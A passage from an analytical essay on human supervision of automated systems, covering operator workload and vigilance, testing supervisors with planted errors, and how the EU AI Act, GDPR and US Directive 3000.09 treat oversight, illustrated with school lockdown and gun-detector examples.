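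In these experiments, consent has an advantage when decisions are few enough for a person to look at each one properly, but loses it when requests pile up, so they do not show that either arrangement is always better. This roughly matches an earlier survey of airline pilots by Olson and Sarter. Most pilots preferred consent in normal conditions, but exception under time pressure or high workload, or when a task was complex or not very important. The experiments also support requiring approval for lockdowns but not for camera turns, since lockdowns are rare enough that approving them takes little attention, though it may take time.

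### How many machines one person can supervise

Estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise vary widely:

| What people supervised | Suggested number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft with reliable automation, including their cameras | 2 | Cummings and colleagues |
| Armed aircraft that suppress air defences | 5 | Cummings and colleagues |
| Missiles that search for targets and coordinate among themselves | 8 | Cummings and colleagues |
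| Cruise missiles that need only occasional retargeting | 12 or 16 | Cummings and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |

The two figures for cruise missiles refer to the same experiment, by Cummings and Guerlain. Cummings and colleagues give 12, and Chen and colleagues give 16. The figure of 12 may be safer to use because Cummings worked on the experiment.

The number depends mainly on how often each machine needs a person and for how long. If a vehicle needs attention for *i* seconds and can then manage alone for *a* seconds, one person can serve at most

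*(a + i) ÷ i*

vehicles. With 30 seconds of attention and 150 seconds alone, the limit is 180 ÷ 30 = 6. This assumes perfect timing and no rest, so the practical limit is lower.

One person may be able to manage more machines by giving orders to groups. Scerri, Owens and Sycara (2010), in *User evaluation of a GUI for controlling autonomous persistent surveillance team*, note that earlier work suggested a limit of about four machines per person. In their experiment, soldiers managed up to 30 simulated machines by giving goals to teams, which divided the work among themselves. All the soldiers completed the mission, with very few friendly or civilian casualties. But while a soldier could plausibly direct 30 machines this way, they could not check every action if all 30 acted often.

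Mitchell and colleagues also measured why aircraft had to wait for their operator. In the busier session, 72% of the waiting time came from operators not realising that an aircraft needed them, and 11% from aircraft queueing while the operator dealt with another one. Operators whose aircraft spent more time waiting unnoticed tended to score worse, with a correlation of −0.89.

This corrects the queueing calculation in the first section, which assumed that an operator turns to the next action as soon as the last one is finished. Much of the veto window may pass before the operator notices anything. Fewer actions would shorten the queue but would not help much if the remaining ones were easy to overlook.

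People can easily miss changes on a busy screen. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser had participants supervise simulated air and ground vehicles while also watching for changes on a map. According to Chen and colleagues, participants rarely noticed when the icon of a target they had already found moved. They noticed even less often when the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed at the same moment. An operator could miss a new line in the action stream in the same way if an alarm flashed elsewhere on the screen.

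### Watching cameras

One of the oldest findings in this field is that people detect fewer rare events the longer they watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. In 1948, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional irregular jumps. They missed more jumps as time went on, and the decline became pronounced after about half an hour. In *The Human Ceiling*, a paper for Ambient.ai, Russell writes that the decline usually starts after 15 to 30 minutes.

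Ambient.ai, as a vendor, benefits from showing that people watch badly, but Russell is careful with some of the evidence. Russell rejects a popular security industry claim that operators miss 95% of activity after 22 minutes, because nobody can trace its source. A 1999 government guide does say that attention falls below acceptable levels after 20 minutes of watching screens, but it gives no rate of missed events.

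The number of screens also affects detection. In a 1973 experiment by Tickner and Poulton, people detected 83% to 84% of staged incidents when watching 4 or 9 screens, but only about 64% when watching 16. There may therefore be a range in which adding cameras barely reduces detection. The upper limit presumably depends on how much is happening in each picture.

Newark, New Jersey, went far beyond that range. Its police camera system grew from 14 cameras to 146, with two operators on each shift at the full size. Piza, Caplan and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol*, report what happened to the operators' output:

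| Weekly average | First 19 weeks | After growth to 146 cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that operators detected and reported | 26.84 | 2.11 |
| Arrests and other enforcement actions | 9.47 | 1.22 |

Weekly detections fell by 36% to 47% with each new phase of cameras. Limited attention can explain only part of this. If the operators had spread the same attention over more cameras, they would have found fewer incidents per camera, but the total need not have fallen by 92%. Perhaps the city put its first cameras in the busiest places, or the operators' early enthusiasm wore off.

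The operators also said they often did not bother to report what they saw, because their reports joined the same queue as other police calls and officers would arrive too late. One said that by the time a car got there, the people involved would be "long gone". Enforcement followed about 35% of detections at first and 58% later, which is consistent with operators starting to report only the cases most likely to get a response. So part of the apparent fall in vigilance may have been a reasonable response to slow police.

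Piza and colleagues tested a remedy for both problems. They randomly assigned 38 groups of cameras to either the usual arrangement or a new one, in which an extra operator watched only the cameras assigned to it and could call two dedicated patrol cars by radio. Violent crime and social disorder fell significantly compared with the other areas, but drug activity hardly changed. Since the trial added the operator and the cars together, it cannot separate their effects. But it suggests that people watch more usefully when somebody acts on what they see. An operator whose cancellations never reach the police in time might give up in the same way.

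### What a low intervention rate means

The Newark figures show how hard it is to judge supervisors by how often they act. The same difficulty arises when they cancel automatic actions. If a supervisor never cancels a correct action, then

*cancellations = actions × share that are wrong × share of wrong actions caught.*

The number of cancellations in a log doesn't show how many errors the supervisor missed. If a supervisor cancels 9 of 1,000 actions in a month, they may have caught 9 of 10 errors and missed one, or caught 9 of 90 and missed 81.

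The evidence on people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

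These users seem to have moved from approving each step (human-in-the-loop control) to watching and stepping in (human-on-the-loop control). They may have interrupted more often because they watched closely and knew what to look for. They may also have given the agent harder tasks, on which it made more mistakes, or let it go further in the wrong direction before noticing. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before they became experienced. Nobody can judge the supervision from the interruptions without knowing how many mistakes there were to catch.

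### Planting known errors

A manager can settle the question by secretly adding errors to the machine's actions and counting how many the supervisor catches. Skitka's experiment worked this way, and airports use a similar method when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If the manager in the example above planted 50 errors, the attentive supervisor would catch about 45 and the inattentive one about 5.

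The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors the system made. If a supervisor catches 90% of the planted errors and correctly cancels 9 real actions, the system probably made about 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10 real errors. If the supervisor catches only 10% of the planted errors and cancels the same 9 actions, the system probably made about 90. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier to spot, the estimate will be too high for the supervisor's catch rate and too low for the system's errors.

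Measuring how often a supervisor catches errors also takes a fair number of tests. A supervisor who normally catches only 55% of errors would still catch five out of five about 5% of the time. If a supervisor catches 45 out of 50, the true rate probably lies between 79% and 96%, which is precise enough to tell a good supervisor from a bad one.

For gun alerts, the manager would have to plant both false alarms and pictures of real guns, and check that the operator cancelled only the false alarms. If the manager planted only false alarms, an operator who never cancelled would fail every test, but one who cancelled everything without looking would pass.

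These tests carry some risk. A planted alert must not lock any doors or reach people outside the test, the way the alert at Kenwood reached ten police recipients before staff had reviewed it. Operators may also mistake a real gun for a test. The safest rule is for operators to respond to every alert as if it were real, and for the software to reveal a test only after the operator has decided.

Planted errors may also improve the supervision they measure. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people stayed more alert when the machine's reliability kept changing, and planted errors make a security system look less reliable without doing harm. This benefit is an inference from their result, and a site could check it by comparing shifts with many planted errors against shifts with few.

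### Other remedies

In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation did not report and to follow its wrong instructions. Each member may have assumed that the other was checking. This suggests that having two people in a control room look at the same alert may not catch more errors, although a second person with different information, such as a guard at the door, might still help.

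Training worked better, but only partly. In the same experiment, teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, because people can question a wrong instruction but have no reason to look for a problem when an alert is missing. Training might help a reviewer reject an alert that mistakes a clarinet for a gun, but it would be less likely to help anyone notice a gun the software missed.

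Telling people they will be held accountable for their decisions may not help. Mosier and colleagues tried this with pilots and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. A policy that blames the operator for every wrong lockdown could therefore leave the error rate unchanged.

If attention drops after 20 to 30 minutes (the vigilance decrement), operators could change places that often. Covering one post around the clock already takes at least 4.2 full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 40. Giving everyone half of each hour off would double that to 8.4, so most sites would have to use that half hour for patrols or paperwork. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Squire and colleagues in which switching tasks slowed responses by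 several seconds, especially with automation. Such a delay would use up much of a 10-second countdown, so the new operator should have a moment to settle in before the previous one leaves.

Showing the supervisor the machine's reasons or its uncertainty does not always help. Mitchell's participants did badly with the display that predicted overload, which gave them plenty to consider. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, report an experiment in which people took longer to choose routes when automation was high, because they spent time verifying an imperfect aid. They conclude that the display should make the machine's reasons quick to check. For a gun alert, that might mean showing an enlarged picture of the object beside a few seconds of video, rather than a paragraph of explanation or a score of 0.97.

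The timing of the machine's answer also affects how people use it. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people looked for targets with an automated aid. When people saw the aid's answer together with the picture, they tended to rely on it too much, but when they had to decide first, they tended to keep their own answer even if the aid's was better. Hiding the machine's answer at first therefore replaces one bias with another. It seems worth doing where the machine is often wrong, as with gun alerts, and less so where it is nearly always right, as Microsoft says Defender is when it decides to isolate a computer.

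The last remedy is to give some of the work back to people. Manzey and colleagues (2008) tested an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process. About half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those with the most automation became worse at doing the job by hand. Manzey and colleagues recommend medium levels of automation where people need to keep their manual skills. A control room might, for instance, have operators steer the cameras themselves for part of each shift.

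However, frequent small changes in who does what can cause confusion. Ruff and Calhoun found that people performed better when two linked tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. With mixed levels, people sometimes acted on a false belief about what the machine would do, as the tactical director did when he ordered the Patriot launchers to get ready. If operators take back the cameras for an hour, they should probably take back all of them, with a clear sign on the screen that automatic turning is off.

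## What laws require of the supervisor

Many laws rely on people to catch a machine's errors, though people often missed them in experiments. The main European and American rules on supervised automation call for training, warnings and a way to stop the machine. None of them guarantees the supervisor a minimum amount of time to stop it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extra rules on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the requirement that people be able to oversee such a system "effectively" while it is in use. This duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article puts a duty on the supervisors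 themselves.

The provider has to make several things possible. First, supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to notice when it goes wrong. In the invented control room from the first section, the operator would need to know that a score of 0.97 does not mean a 97% chance of a rifle, and that nearly all gun alerts at a site with few guns are false. A manual can explain the score, but the share of false alerts depends on the site, so somebody there has to count them.

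Supervisors must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias and to interpret the output correctly. The warning about bias is sensible, but in the experiments, training people about bias did not help them notice events that the machine failed to report.

Article 14 also lists the power to disregard, override or reverse an output. An operator who overrides a lockdown alert in time prevents the lockdown, while one who reverses it unlocks the doors after several hundred people have already hidden. Because the article joins these powers with "or", a provider could argue that a button for unlocking the doors is enough.

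Finally, supervisors must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". A factory robot can do this by standing still. A door is safe locked if there is a gunman, but probably unlocked if the system has mistaken a contractor's nail gun for a weapon. The operator presses the button based on their own judgment of the threat, so the provider cannot decide in advance which state is safe.

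All these duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 sets no time limit. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble refers to timing more directly. As reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it states that high-risk systems should help the supervisor decide "if, when and how to intervene". But recitals guide how a law is interpreted and create no duties of their own.

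A much stricter clause covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This human-in-the-loop requirement rules out a countdown that triggers a lockdown unless someone cancels it. EU or national law can waive the second check for police and border control where it would be disproportionate.

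Two people looking at the same blurred face are likely to make the same mistake, so a second check probably stops fewer false matches than it would if their mistakes were independent. If each checker wrongly confirmed 10% of false matches, independent mistakes would let only 1% past both. In the experiments, two-person crews caught no more automation errors than people working alone. The recital also lets the person operating the system count as one of the two checkers.

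### Which security systems are high-risk

Article 14 probably would not apply to most of the systems in the earlier sections, even in Europe. Annex III, the Act's main list of high-risk uses, covers particular purposes in areas such as biometrics, education and critical infrastructure, and a system is not included just because its actions are fast or frightening.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include a camera that only turns towards movement. The camera would be covered if it also identified people by their faces. At a waterworks or a power supplier, it might be covered as a "safety component", because the recitals describe such components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's safety. The same camera at an army base would be exempt, since the Act does not apply to military uses. The recitals also exclude components used solely for cybersecurity,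 so a system that automatically isolates a power company's computers would probably not be covered either.

Gun detectors are harder to classify. They recognise objects, so they do not count as biometric identification, and the entries on education cover admissions, grading and cheating in tests. But Annex III also lists systems used to dispatch police and other emergency services. A detector that only shows a guard a picture is probably not high-risk, while one that summons the police by itself may be. A vendor could avoid the duties by letting a person decide whether to call the police. That would be a fairly good outcome if the person had time to look at the picture.

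Automatic door locking is the least likely of the three to count as high-risk AI. A controller that locks the doors whenever an alert arrives follows a fixed rule, whereas the Act's definition of AI requires a system to infer its outputs from its inputs. A regulator could treat the detector and the locks as one system, but that system would still have to be on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Some AI safety components also count as high-risk because they belong to products, such as lifts, that an outside body has to check, but ordinary doors are unlikely to qualify this way. A mistaken lockdown does far more harm than a mistaken camera turn, yet it may well have no Article 14 supervisor.

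### A deadline that moved

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July, and according to National Law Review it entered into force on 27 July. The duties for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

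The Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to Article 14, so the amendment seems to have moved the start date without changing the duties. Under the Act's transitional rules, a system already on the market when the duties start generally has to meet them only after a significant change to its design, although public authorities have a separate, later deadline. This gives vendors some reason to sell their detectors early and avoid significant design changes.

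### Rules about decisions on individuals

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

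The rule fits a refused loan much better than a lockdown. In a lockdown, several hundred people hide, but the system has made no decision about any of them from their data. If his school were in Europe, the student with the clarinet at Lawton Chiles would have a stronger claim under the rule than they would, because the software analysed his image and armed police came looking for someone of his description, which is surely a significant effect.

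Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a decision counts as solely automated unless human review is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who sees a still picture for a few seconds may not meet that standard, which weakens a vendor's argument that the decision was not solely automated because a reviewer approved the picture.

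In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. By analogy, if a school nearly always locks down when it receives an unreviewed gun alert, the alert itself might be the automated decision, even though somebody at the school formally gives the order. No court has applied the case to gun detection, so this is only a plausible extension.

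Turning a camera to follow someone would rarely count, because being filmed does not usually affect a person as seriously as losing a loan. It does record more of the person's movements, which other data protection rules limit. Disabling an employee's account is more likely to count, particularly if the employee cannot work for several days.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a looser rule. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. Organisations may make most such decisions as long as they inform the people affected, let them comment and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, which includes face recognition data.

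An operator who lets a countdown run out arguably took part in the decision if they studied the picture and chose not to cancel, but did not if they were letting in a delivery at the time. In both cases the log shows only that nobody pressed the button, so an organisation that wanted to rely on its supervisor would need a record of what the supervisor had looked at. Without one, on-the-loop control is probably just automated decision-making under both tests. The law then gives rights to the person affected, but they can contest the decision only after the police response is over.

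### Directive 3000.09

The US military has the most detailed rules on supervised automatic action. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It covers lethal and non-lethal force, but not unarmed platforms or cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a turning camera or software that isolates computers.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous system designed to let operators intervene and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Of these rules, this definition comes closest to describing the veto window. But it concerns what designers intended, and doesn't specify how much damage is unacceptable or how quickly a real operator reacts.

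Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches this category to human-on-the-loop control. It matches the department's "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, to human-in-the-loop control. A weapon's category can depend on orders as well as engineering. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its operators have still made the final decision to attack.

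New autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Operator-supervised systems that defend an occupied base or vessel against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from this review if they select only equipment, not people, as targets. Testing, training and the other design rules still apply to them.

So a weapon can skip the review because a person supervises it, even when that person has the least time. There are decent reasons for this. Such weapons have a long record and defend a known place, and a base under missile attack cannot wait for a committee. But supervision of a C-RAM gun, with its half-second override, hardly seems a strong enough safeguard to replace a review. The limit to materiel also gives aircrew little protection, since a crewed aircraft is still materiel.

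Some of the design rules address what went wrong with Patriot in 2003. Displays must clearly show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. With such a display, the tactical director might have known that "ready" meant "fire". Training must cover the system's limitations under realistic conditions. The Patriot crews had not learned about known misclassifications. A system must also keep each engagement within the time and area that its commanders intended. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or ask the operator.

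The general standard requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but does not require a human in the loop. A commander can exercise this judgment by assessing an area and deciding to deploy a weapon that then acts alone.

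A defence official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive an operator has always been in the loop. The official may have meant that someone in the chain of command is always responsible. If the official meant that weapons have to work this way, the statement is hard to reconcile with the directive, which defines weapons that need no further operator input and sets out how to approve them. Just Security notes that "appropriate levels" of human judgment has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right amount of judgment varies with the situation.

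### The 2026 revisions

The directive's 2023 wording may no longer be current. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline.

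The order requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Unlike the directive's definition of supervised weapons, this definition does not require correction before the damage occurs. Isolating a wrongly released computer virus and apologising for a wrongly fired missile could therefore both count as corrective action, though the apology would undo little of the damage.

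Other changes point towards more on-the-loop control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine from April 2026 in which AI is expected to start actions while people monitor it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and adequate monitoring data. The bill would also create a central record of failures and near misses. That record could be the most useful part, because it would let people learn from near misses, which are far more common than shootdowns.

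Rules also need staff to apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that a congressional watchdog surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly excuse this. But the office that helps teach the department's guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February.

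### What American schools have to show

No comparable rule governs a school's gun detector. There appears to be no federal minimum for its accuracy or for how long a reviewer must look, and NFPA 3000 leaves the start of a lockdown to local plans. States have influenced the choice of product mainly through funding. In 2024, for example, Kansas lawmakers drafted conditions for a school security grant requiring the software to be in use in at least 30 states and to recognise hundreds of types of firearm. Such conditions favour an established vendor, and a detector could meet both without giving anyone at the school time to cancel a lockdown.

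School districts can ask for more in their contracts, such as a minimum review time or a record of rejected alerts. But they depend on vendors' claims to compare products. In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, took action against Evolv, a maker of walk-through scanners, over such claims.

The FTC alleged that Evolv falsely advertised its scanners as able to detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* also lists Evolv's claim that the scanners would cut staffing costs by 70%, and reports that they missed a 7-inch knife later used in a school stabbing. The complaint, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, also stated that the scanners detect only metal, although Evolv had insisted they were not metal detectors.

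The proposed settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about detecting weapons, reducing false alarms or outperforming metal detectors. It also let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Government Technology reports that Baltimore's public school system signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract in 2024, while the investigation was under way. The settlement did not let the school system cancel that contract because it was signed after June 2023.

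The settlement was about honesty in advertising. It set no minimum accuracy for scanners, so Evolv could go on selling a poor scanner if it described the scanner truthfully. It also did not establish the allegations as facts. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the settlement but wrote only that Evolv had "allegedly" made the claims. Other vendors could still learn from the settlement that a company advertising human review as a safeguard should have evidence that its reviewers catch false alerts in the time they get. The lawsuit over the Kenwood alert may do more for supervision, because the students want a court to require procedures that stop anyone from responding to a cancelled alert.

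### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies and argued that rules of this kind can make matters worse. He claimed that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them, because they defer to the machine's mistakes and often overrule its correct decisions. He also argued that an agency can point to its human overseer to justify a system that would otherwise look too flawed to use, and that when the system fails, the overseer gets the blame instead of the people who bought or built it.

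Green wants agencies to show, before adopting a system, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public should then be able to review and reject their case. He does not conclude that agencies should simply remove the human.

Green's first claim is too general. In the experiments, people caught failures efficiently when monitoring was their only task. Whether supervision works depends on the task, the display and the time available. But this supports Green's remedy, since a school could only learn how well its own supervisors perform by testing them.

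Article 14, which became law two years after Green's paper, names automation bias and demands effective oversight, but whether that solves the problem he describes depends on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists, which may miss ineffective oversight, with experiments on real users, which cost much more. If regulators settle for a checklist that only confirms the stop button exists, Green's second claim will apply to Article 14 too.

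The most practical reply is that schools will buy gun detectors anyway, and a weak supervisor is better than none. An operator who stops one false lockdown in five still spares everyone in the building that one. But this holds only if having a supervisor does not change what the school allows the machine to do. If a school automates its doors only because it has a supervisor, four in five false lockdowns now go through that would not have happened under manual control. Green's argument is strongest in that case, and a law that accepts untested supervisors makes it more likely.

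### The same ten seconds under each test

The invented lockdown shows how the tests differ, if we suppose that all of them apply to this room. The doors lock and the loudspeakers sound after 10 seconds, but the operator's cancellation takes effect after 14, so the operator cannot prevent the false lockdown even with good training and a working button.

| Test | Could this supervisor satisfy it on paper? |
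|---|---|
| AI Act: understand the system, its output and automation bias | Yes, with a course and a manual |
| AI Act: disregard, override or reverse | Probably, by unlocking the doors afterwards |
| AI Act: stop button | Yes, if nobody checks when it takes effect |
| AI Act: "effectively" overseen | Only if the regulator uses a checklist |
| AI Act: two people confirm a biometric match | No, because the doors lock without confirmation |
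| GDPR and UK: human involvement in the decision | Probably not, though a log might make it look that way |
| Directive 3000.09: stop the action before unacceptable damage | Only if a false lockdown counts as acceptable |
| Directive 3000.09: appropriate human judgment | Yes, if whoever switched the system on judged the risks beforehand |

The two-person check is the hardest to satisfy with a powerless supervisor, because nothing happens until people act. But two people clicking quickly would still produce a good record. The GDPR and UK tests are also demanding, but an organisation that fails them can often keep acting automatically if it offers the safeguards.

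Suppose the designers lengthen the countdown to 30 seconds, so that this operator can usually cancel in time. The supervision is now far more useful, but an inspector who checked only training, the stop button and appropriate judgment would give both control rooms the same marks.
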